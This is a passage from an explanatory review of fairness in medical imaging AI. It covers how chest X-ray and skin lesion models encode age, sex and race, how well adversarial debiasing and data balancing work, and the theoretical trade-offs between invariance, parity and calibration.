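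For effusion (fluid around the lungs), they trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers and five random starting points. They then measured two things for each model:

- How much Z reveals about age. A linear probe's average error was 11.9 years for ordinary models, compared with 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 for guessing the average age every time.
- How unfair the model is. They estimated how fast the odds of a positive prediction change with each year of age, separately for patients with and without the finding, and averaged the two rates. A value of 0.01 means a change of about 10% per decade.

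If encoding age causes the unfairness, models with larger age errors should be fairer, so age error and unfairness should have a negative rank correlation. To check this, the team also removed some images to create two datasets, one with a stronger link between age and effusion and one with almost none. The last row of the table comes from a separate model for skin conditions.

| Data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
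|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | <0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The test produced the expected results for the two altered datasets. It also showed that a probe alone is a poor guide to fairness. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on data with the strengthened link.

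The acne models were much less likely to detect acne in older patients, but reducing the age information did not reliably make them fairer. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less accurate labels. But the evidence that acne differs from effusion in this way is weak, because the correlation for acne is close to the one they treat as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

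In another test on enlarged hearts, models that encoded more information about race tended to have larger gaps in error rates between Black and White patients (a rank correlation of 0.469). Some models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

Balancing the data worked better than gradient reversal. The effusion models trained on balanced data were fairer than those trained on the original data, with almost the same AUROC (0.883 and 0.882). With the strengthened link, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness and slightly lowered AUROC. Ordinary models also had their highest AUROC, 0.901, in this setting. The team probably altered the test data too, because the number of test images differs between the three datasets. If so, age was a useful clue in the test with the strengthened link, as it is for the ordinary model in the invented study above.

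The test cannot show that a link is an artefact of sampling. A shortcut usually means a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting link to the disease. Brown and colleagues instead define it as any effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and a real biological link can meet that definition.

### Skin lesions and missing patients

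Data collection can also leave one group with too few patients, a different problem from a false link. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in seven steps. Within each sex, half the lesions were malignant, so sex did not predict the label. They compared an ordinary model, a model that also learned to predict sex, and a model with an adversary on a test set with equal numbers of men and women.

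With mostly male training data, all three models did better for men. With balanced or mostly female data, the ordinary model already did about equally well for both sexes, so an adversary had little to correct. Raumanns and colleagues report that the adversary reduced sex bias when women outnumbered men in the training data. But one of these improvements came from training data containing only women, where an adversary cannot learn to tell the sexes apart, so hiding sex cannot explain it. The team used different software for the adversarial model than for the other two, which may have contributed to the improvement, and they did no significance tests.

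Adversarial training can discourage a model from using sex, but it cannot make up for the missing images of women. The images also contained little information about sex to hide. The model trained to predict sex reached an AUROC of only 0.732 with balanced data, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* reports 0.723 for another set of skin images.

The team then varied the mix of patients' ages in the training data. All three models did best for people aged 50 or under, even when this group made up only 5% of the data. The adversary did not remove the difference, and its results varied most between runs. Lesions may be harder to classify on older skin, where wrinkles and changes in pigment can obscure them.

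Skin tone raises the same problem of missing patients. *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026) trained models on images, about 75% of which showed lighter skin, and tested cancer detection on Brazilian photographs. Its fairness score divides the lowest true positive rate of any skin-tone group by the highest, then averages this ratio over malignant and benign lesions. Adding an adversary raised the score from 0.42 to 0.45 with a standard image network and from 0.47 to 0.56 with a network pretrained on skin images. However, the Brazilian data include only one malignant and one benign lesion on the darkest skin type. If the team scored all six skin types separately, a mistake on either image would reduce one of the two ratios to zero.

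Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, compared adversarial debiasing with simpler remedies. They fed a small neural network a cancer probability from each image, along with clinical data such as age and gender. One remedy resampled the training data so that gender and diagnosis were no longer linked. Another adjusted the finished predictions to equalise positive rates. Each cell below gives balanced accuracy, then the gap in positive predictions between men and women.

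| Dataset | No remedy | Resampling | Adversary | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 (Brazil) | 0.837, 0.095 | 0.841, 0.103 | 0.835, 0.111 | 0.818, 0.002 |
| HIBA (Argentina) | 0.839, 0.163 | 0.835, 0.159 | 0.823, 0.159 | 0.792, 0.005 |
| MIDAS (US) | 0.689, 0.132 | 0.690, 0.142 | 0.678, 0.112 | 0.693, 0.007 |

Adjusting the predictions almost eliminated the gap, but the method directly optimises for that. It did not always equalise true positive rates. In the US data, the gap in those rates grew from 0.053 to 0.085.

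The adversary had little chance to work. Rocha and Krohling chose its weight for a combination of all three remedies and then reused it. In the Brazilian data, that weight was only 0.003. The classifier also received the rebuilt patient data instead of Z. Those data included gender, so the network had to restore it to rebuild them accurately. The results are good evidence against this particular set-up but weak evidence against adversaries in general.

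### Deciding whether a link is an artefact

A researcher first needs to know how each person entered the dataset. Zhao and colleagues recruited HIV patients partly from outpatient clinics and controls partly through internet posts and word of mouth, so the age difference between the two groups probably reflects recruitment. In an example from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease. Making the disease equally common in the data from each place would not solve this, because the scans would still show different stages.

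The researcher also needs to know whether the disease changes the features that reveal the attribute. HIV, for example, speeds up brain ageing. The ordinary HIV model relied on regions near the ventricles and cerebellum, which change with age. The adversarial model made little use of these regions, so it may have lost some real evidence of infection.

In Zhao and colleagues' third task, estimating bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays, the link between sex and age was partly an artefact of the data and partly biological. The boys in the data were older on average. Girls' bones also mature earlier, so the same X-ray can indicate different ages in a boy and a girl. The ordinary model tended to overestimate girls' ages compared with boys'. The team trained an adversary to hide sex, using a resampled set of boys and girls with matching ages, and the average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months. But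 a doctor would know the child's sex, so developers could give it to the model instead.

If every patient in a dataset is older than every control, no method can separate the effects of age and disease from the data alone. There may also be confounders that nobody has identified. Zhao and colleagues handled one known confounder at a time, but routine hospital scans vary in quality, equipment and patient population. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* warns that imbalances in technical and demographic variables can mislead a model trained on such scans.

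Testing on a matched subset cannot show whether the developers were wrong about the link, because matching removes it whether or not it is real. Suppose that in the invented example the disease really is three times as common in older people. The model that cannot detect age would still score higher on a matched subset, 0.75 against 0.69, although it would do worse in practice. Testing it on unselected patients from the clinic that will use it would expose the mistake as poor calibration. Of the people it gave a risk of 75%, 90% of the older ones and 50% of the younger ones would be ill. If the link were an artefact and the developers had left it in, the ordinary model would be miscalibrated instead. Among people with the sign on their scan, it would predict a risk of 90% for older patients and 50% for younger ones, when 75% of each group were ill.

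## Chest X-rays: race that models detect without being told

Race in chest X-rays is a harder case than age in brain scans. Researchers knew which parts of a brain scan change with age, but nobody has worked out which features of an X-ray reveal race. Radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can do it very accurately.

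They trained networks to predict self-reported race from three collections of X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The table gives the AUROC for identifying Black patients.

| Training data | Test on MIMIC-CXR | Test on CheXpert | Test on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
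| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The networks lost little accuracy at other hospitals, so they cannot have relied mainly on one hospital's practices. Results were similar for Asian and White patients, with AUROCs of at least 0.914. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

### Explanations that failed

Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations by trying to predict race from the suspected feature alone. They also removed the feature or held it constant to see whether the network could still predict race.

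| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Body build | X-rays of patients with similar body-mass index | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | Up to 0.61 |
| Disease | Only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | These features without the image | 0.65 |
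| Image quality | X-rays reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Image quality | X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

Information about race was spread across the image. In most cases, a network given only one-ninth of the X-ray did almost as well as one given all of it. Networks also kept their accuracy on images filtered to leave only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could not recognise these images as X-rays.

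These tests do not rule out anatomy altogether. An X-ray shows much more about a person's proportions than body-mass index does. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible after clipping, and that models could combine many weak clues. The AUROC was only 0.75 when they trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, which fits less well with their other results. They do not discuss this figure in the main text. Balancing data in this way often means discarding images, so a smaller training set could account for some of the drop.

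The way staff take and process the images partly explains how models detect race. If a hospital uses a portable machine more often for one racial group, for example, the look of a portable image becomes a clue to race. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that acquisition and processing settings affect how models recognise race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy. Acquisition settings cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race when all the training images came from one type of equipment or one hospital site.

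Other kinds of scan may differ. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, models predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution. They predicted race less accurately, and their performance dropped at other institutions. The study attributes their limited success at predicting race to known confounders that differ between racial groups.

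Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make a medical imaging model "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race. Developers can use adversarial training without knowing which features these are, but the training still has to remove a signal spread across the whole image.

### Why encoding race does not show that a disease model uses it

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race to predict disease. Suppose a representation Z consists of two numbers, and a disease model uses only their sum. Two patients from different groups, with Z = (3, 2) and Z = (2, 3), get the same predicted risk because both sums are 5. If the first number is always larger in one group and the second is always larger in the other, a probe that subtracts one from the other will identify every patient's group, even though the disease model does not use that difference.

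Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested this on real images in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They froze several networks, including some that had never learned to detect disease, and trained a new final layer on each to predict race from CheXpert X-rays.

| What the frozen network had learned | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
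|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To classify everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe could predict race from the features of the network trained on photographs, which had never processed an X-ray, as well as it could from the features of the disease models. A probe result of 0.78 therefore isn't evidence that a network learned about race while learning about disease. Glocker and colleagues describe a successful probe as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses race.

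They also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, and examined the directions in which its representation varied most. Sex varied mainly along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. This resembles the example above, where disease and group depend on different combinations of the same numbers. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that inspecting plots can miss weak links. Statistical tests did show that pleural effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients.

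Unequal error rates can have causes other than a model's use of race. Black patients in both datasets were younger on average, and the disease model's features grouped younger patients with healthy ones. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test patients so that age and disease prevalence matched across racial groups. For "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

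| Measure and dataset | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, no finding, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, no finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| True positive rate, effusion, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| True positive rate, effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Matching removed most of the gap for "no finding" but none of the gap for effusion. The first result suggests that most of the underdiagnosis gap came from differences between the patients rather than a response to race itself. The gap can still cause harm, because the hospital treats the original, unmatched patients, and in Boston the model classified a quarter of ill Black patients as healthy. The effusion gap could come from the model, errors in the labels, or differences that the team did not match.

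### Foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks, so information about race in their embeddings can reach many of the predictors built on them. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared one such model with a network trained on CheXpert, using X-rays from 42,884 patients. The foundation model's features differed more between the sexes and between racial groups than the other network's did. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe on a vision-language model's embeddings with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, on 480 X-rays. It reports that the model encoded sex, age and race beyond what the radiologists could recognise.

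*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* measured how much predictions depend on this information. For each characteristic, the team subtracted from the embedding whatever a linear model could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained the predictor of X-ray findings and measured how much its AUROC fell.

| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
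|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict from the embedding than race, but removing it lowered performance about 12 times as much. The size of the drop depended mainly on how closely a characteristic was linked to the findings in patients' records, and this link accounted for about half of the variation.

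After the team removed race, the difference in AUROC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. This is weaker evidence against removal than it seems, because linear removal subtracts the same constant from the representation of every patient in a racial group. With a fixed linear predictor, this leaves the ranking of patients within each group unchanged, so a group's AUROC could change only if the team retrained the predictor. Removal might still narrow gaps in missed cases at a shared threshold, which depend on the level of the scores as well as their order. The removal was also incomplete: a small neural network still recovered race with an AUROC of 0.91.

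Part of the 0.071 difference may be due to chance, because the smallest groups have the least reliable AUROCs and so are the most likely to have the highest or lowest. The four groups' AUROCs, averaged over models and findings, ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

### Generating the same X-ray with a different race

A more direct test would change a patient's race in the image, leave everything else alone, and check whether the disease prediction changes. No such pairs of X-rays exist, so Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, generate them. Their method has four steps:

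1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a shorter code.
2. A second network shifts the code in the direction that makes it less informative about race. Researchers call the result a disentangled representation, because it separates race from the rest of the image.
3. A diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing noise, produces a version of the X-ray for each race from this code.
4. The disease model makes a prediction for each version, and a statistical test checks whether the predictions differ.

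The method can test a finished model without retraining it, and it works the same way for sex. On artificial data, it flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of fair ones. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, it flagged about 96% of strongly biased models and about 15% of the least biased models.

The test's false alarms limit its use for routine screening. If 20 of 100 models were biased, the test would raise about 19 correct alarms and 18 false ones, based on its rates on artificial data. The test also depends on the generator changing only race. Ma and colleagues assume that race can be separated from the rest of the image, which is hard to verify when nobody knows which features reveal race. If the generator also made an effusion fainter, the prediction should change, but the test would count that change as bias.

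### Debiasing compared with simple balancing

None of these tests shows whether debiasing improves care. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They predicted "no finding", collapsed lung and fracture, and grouped patients by race, sex and age. The alternatives were of three kinds:

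- **Simple changes to the data.** One repeated images from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. Another trained a separate model for each group.
- **Methods that equalise error rates.** One used an adversary that tried to guess the group from the model's score and the true label, as in the heart-disease and COVID-19 studies. Two used penalties on differences in scores between groups, and one imposed equality as a constraint.
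- **Methods that aim to help the worst-served group.** One gave more weight to groups with a high loss. Two gave more weight to patients whom the model predicted badly, without using group membership.

The goal of the third kind is minimax fairness, under which one model is fairer than another if it makes fewer errors in the group it serves worst. Making a model worse for the other groups does not make it fairer by this definition.

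No method was significantly better on any measure than balancing the group sizes. The adversary and the two penalties equalized error rates across racial groups only at high weights. At those weights, AUROC was substantially lower, calibration was worse, and no group had gained. Whenever a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too. Choosing settings by the worst-served group's AUROC led to weak penalties that left the gaps in place.

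The labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, were also often wrong. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that the software had marked "no finding" and agreed with the label on only 64.1% of them. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Some of the measured gap between age groups may therefore reflect wrong labels, which adversarial debiasing cannot correct. Much of the research on underdiagnosis in these datasets uses the same labels.

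Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues recommend finding out what causes a gap before trying to close it. For example, older patients often have several illnesses at once, which can make their X-rays harder to interpret regardless of the training method.

### Fairness at the original hospital

Two members of that team, working with different colleagues, later reported a better result for adversarial debiasing. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four findings, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined) and six training methods. They then tested the models on five other datasets.

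| Dataset | Location | Images | Share aged 80 or over | Share with effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 11.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 5.9% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 7.5% |

They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate of missed illness. The gap between patients over 80 and those under 40 reached 30 percentage points. They measured encoding with a linear probe on each finished model.

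Models that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. The reasoning resembles that of Brown and colleagues' shortcut test, and it goes further than a probe on a single model. It does not prove that encoding caused the gaps, because the models differed in training methods and settings, which could affect both encoding and the gaps. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues that the ability to decode a group does not by itself explain unfairness.

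Two of the methods, DANN and CDANN, used an adversary on Z. DANN is the gradient-reversal method of Ganin and colleagues, and CDANN is a version that takes the diagnosis into account. For enlarged hearts, the rates at which ordinary models missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest patients. DANN closed this gap with a similar AUROC, as did a method that gives more weight to the worst-served group.

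This looks more favourable than the 2022 comparison, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues searched a large number of models for the best combinations of fairness and AUROC, whereas the earlier study tracked how results for each group changed as the penalty grew. The two studies have similar findings on calibration. In the 2024 study, fairer models for "no finding" had larger differences in calibration between groups, which AUROC does not reflect, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

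### Why the fairest model at home may not be the fairest elsewhere

A model's AUROC in Boston was a good guide to its AUROC at the other hospitals, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated across models (0.98). For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

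Yang, Zhang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into parts:

gap at new hospital = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

In one example, a model for "no finding" was trained at Stanford and tested in Boston. Its false positive rates for women and men were nearly equal at Stanford, differing by only 0.1 percentage points, but this did not carry over to Boston. There, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

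A model can be fair at the hospital where it was trained for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose one hospital X-rays most older patients in bed with a portable machine, which lowers their disease scores by 10 points. Model A recognises older patients and adds 10 points to their scores, so it misses disease equally often in old and young patients. Model B cannot recognise age, so it misses disease more often in older patients. A second hospital X-rays everyone standing up. Model A still adds 10 points to older patients' scores, so it gives them too many false alarms, while model B treats both groups alike. At a third hospital that X-rays patients the same way as the first, model A would again be fairer.

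Chance also affects the measured gaps between groups. MIMIC-CXR's test set had 5,027 images of Black women. If collapsed lung was as common among them as in the whole dataset, only about 170 of those images showed it, and chance would typically shift the measured rate of missed cases by about three percentage points. Anyone who picks the model with the smallest gap from hundreds will therefore tend to pick one whose gap was small partly by chance in the original dataset.

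### Choosing a model for a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. They first excluded models whose AUROC was too far below the best ordinary model's, then compared each rule's choice with the fairest model available at the new hospital, in 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute.

Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Of the fairest models at the training hospital, one from each training method, DANN's had the smallest average gap at new hospitals. This is the best evidence from chest X-rays that adversarial removal can help. It fits the invented example, since a model that cannot recognise a group cannot apply a correction that suits only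 one hospital.

The evidence is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison between the two rules. A rank test on 42 results per rule cannot give a value that small, so the test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the data as separate observations. The paper shows the size of the improvement only in a chart. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the findings about race at a new hospital come from Stanford alone.

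A rule based on averages can also work badly for a particular hospital. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own patients if they have enough data, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Hospitals that buy a finished model can at least test it on their own patients before using it. When the 2024 study appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such models on data from other hospitals.

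## Forcing representations to be independent of sex or race: the cost in accuracy and fairness

Among the chest X-ray models, those that revealed least about a patient's group tended to have the smallest fairness gaps at new hospitals. However, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues against removing all group information when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Doing so forces the model to make errors and can create unfairness that the ordinary model did not have.

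### Two kinds of invariance

Marginal invariance means that the representation Z has the same distribution in every group a:

p(z | a) = p(z)

Class-conditional invariance, the aim of the HIV experiment on brain scans, requires this only among patients with the same outcome y:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y)

A marginally invariant Z contains no information about the protected attribute A, whereas a class-conditionally invariant Z can contain some, but no more than the diagnosis does. For example, if a disease is three times as common in men as in women, any Z that indicates the disease also makes it more likely that the patient is a man.

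Each kind of invariance guarantees one fairness criterion for any predictor that uses only Z. The share of a group that such a predictor flags depends only on how Z is distributed in that group. Marginal invariance makes this distribution the same in every group, so the predictor flags the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance makes the distribution the same across groups among ill patients, and also among well patients, so the predictor flags the same share of each group's ill patients and the same share of each group's well patients, which is equalized odds.

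However, predictions can satisfy a fairness measure even if Z reveals everyone's group, as the comparison of adversaries on Z and Ŷ showed.

When prevalence differs between two groups, no useful model can have the same true and false positive rates in both groups and also flag the same share of each. A model with true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups flags a share tπ + f(1 − π) of a group with prevalence π. If prevalence differs, the two shares are equal only when t = f, which means that the model flags healthy patients as often as ill ones.

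### The minimum number of errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the minimum cost of demographic parity, discussed earlier for the Heritage Health data, in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. The result is also due to McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*.

A model that flags the same share q of both groups must be wrong for at least |q − π| of a group with prevalence π, so the two error rates satisfy

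e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 patients, one with a prevalence of 10% and the other 30%. It assumes the best possible model, which flags well patients only after it has flagged every ill one.

| Share flagged in each group | Group 1 (100 ill) | Group 2 (300 ill) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 missed | 300 missed | 400 |
| 10% | None | 200 missed | 200 |
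| 20% | 100 false alarms | 100 missed | 200 |
| 30% | 200 false alarms | None | 200 |
| 40% | 300 false alarms | 100 false alarms | 400 |

This model would make no errors without the parity requirement. The requirement forces some errors, and the developers can choose only which patients they affect. If they flag 20% of each group, the model finds every ill patient in group 1 but only two-thirds of those in group 2, which violates equalized odds.

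Zhao and Gordon point out that at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in prevalence, or 10% in this example. Overall accuracy can hide this error. If group 2 made up only 5% of patients and the model flagged 10% of each group, its overall error rate would be 1%, but it would miss two-thirds of the ill patients in group 2.

They also show that if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups, invariance brings the groups' overall error rates close together, a property called accuracy parity. Accuracy parity may mean little to patients, however. In the 20% row, both groups have an error rate of 10%, but all the errors are false alarms in group 1 and missed cases in group 2.

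One way to avoid the errors that independence forces is to align the groups' representations separately within each outcome, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) does. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds even when prevalence differs between groups, so this alignment does not rule it out.

### Calibration and changes in prevalence

Both kinds of invariance conflict with calibration. Marginal invariance gives both groups the same average prediction, as in the Heritage Health example, and that average cannot equal the prevalence in both groups when the prevalences differ.

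Class-conditional invariance can conflict with calibration when prevalence differs between groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill in group 1 and 300 of 1,000 in group 2, and a model gives only two scores, high and low. In both groups, 80% of ill patients and 10% of well patients get the high score. In group 1, that makes 80 ill and 90 well patients, so 47% of those with the high score are ill. In group 2, it makes 240 ill and 70 well patients, so 77% are ill. No single predicted risk for the high score can be right in both groups. Zhao and Gordon cite proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that this conflict affects every imperfect model when prevalence differs. The conflict concerns the whole set of scores, so a calibrated model can still happen to have equal error rates at one particular threshold.

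Class-conditional invariance has an advantage over demographic parity when prevalence changes. For example, new diagnostic criteria might make a disease more common in one group without changing the distribution of the model's inputs among ill patients or among well patients. Suppose both groups start with a prevalence of 20%, so that the two-score model gives a high score to 24% of each. If prevalence in group 2 rises to 40%, the model gives a high score to 38% of that group. Demographic parity no longer holds, but the error rates are still equal across groups.

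*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* confirms this with models trained on groups with equal prevalence. As the team widened the prevalence difference in the test data, the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19 under marginal invariance. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

That stability depends on the disease presenting as it did before. If patients in one group start coming to hospital at a later stage of the disease, the distribution of Z among ill patients changes too. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) concludes more generally that nobody can guarantee that a representation is fair without data from the population it will be used on.

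Class-conditional invariance can also hide how ill someone is. Suppose 80% of ill women and 40% of ill men have mild disease. For Z to have the same distribution among ill women and ill men, some women with mild disease must get the same Z as men with severe disease. A doctor who used Z to decide who needs urgent treatment would give these women and men the same priority.

### An experiment on seven tasks

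The proofs apply to exact invariance, which real methods only approximate. To measure the effects in practice, the team used five standard datasets on income, occupation, crime, credit and reoffending, none of them clinical, and two tasks with CheXpert X-rays. The X-ray tasks were detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and enlarged hearts, with sex as the protected attribute. In the main comparison, the team deleted half of the positive cases in the group where the outcome was rarer, in both the training and test data.

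They used Fair Normalizing Flows, which encodes each group's data with its own reversible function and trains these functions until the groups' distributions of Z are close. They then trained several kinds of probe on Z, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, and reported the highest AUROC among them.

The table gives averages over three training runs for predicting high-level occupation in the Dutch census data and for predicting edema. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average prediction is from the observed rate.

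| Data and training | AUROC | Best probe for sex | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
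| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the Dutch data, as expected from theory, marginal invariance almost eliminated the gap in positive predictions, but it greatly reduced AUROC and made the error rates far more unequal. After the deletions, 20% of women and 62% of men had high-level occupations. The model's average prediction was about 41% for both, so it was 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 too low for men. In the other four non-clinical datasets, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.18.

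The deletions do not explain most of this damage. With the original prevalences of 33% and 63%, marginal invariance again gave an AUROC of 0.71 on the Dutch data, and the equalized-odds gap was 0.27. The two error rates added up to 70 percentage points, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 30 for an otherwise perfect predictor.

The favourable results for class-conditional invariance are less reliable, because the published averages do not match the individual runs. For the income data, the average equalized-odds gap is given as 0.08, but the three runs have gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, all worse than the ordinary model's 0.28. The occupation, credit and reoffending data have smaller mismatches of the same kind. For marginal invariance, the averages do match the individual runs.

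### Why the X-ray results look better

For edema, marginal invariance halved the equalized-odds gap and lowered AUROC by only 0.01. The results for enlarged hearts were similar. The two ordinary models used as baselines differed, which could explain why these results seem to contradict the Dutch result.

When error rates are nearly equal, some gap in positive predictions remains because prevalence differs. Judging by the class-conditional models, this gap is about 27 percentage points for the Dutch data and 5 for edema. The ordinary Dutch model had a gap of 30 points, so its error rates were already close to equal, and reducing the gap to 1 point pushed them far past equality. The ordinary edema model had a gap of 15 points. Results at different strengths show that reducing this gap first brought the error rates together and then drove them apart.

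| Weight on hiding sex (edema, marginal) | AUROC | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |

Calibration worsened at every step. At the highest weight, the model overestimated women's risk of edema by 7 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3. In the test data, 21% of women and 31% of men had edema, so these errors are large for a doctor who relies on the predicted risk.

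There are two reasons to be cautious about the small loss in AUROC. Removal was incomplete, since a probe could still predict sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.62. The team also kept only versions of each X-ray model with at least 90% of the ordinary model's AUROC on validation data, which would have excluded any version with a loss as large as the one on the Dutch data.

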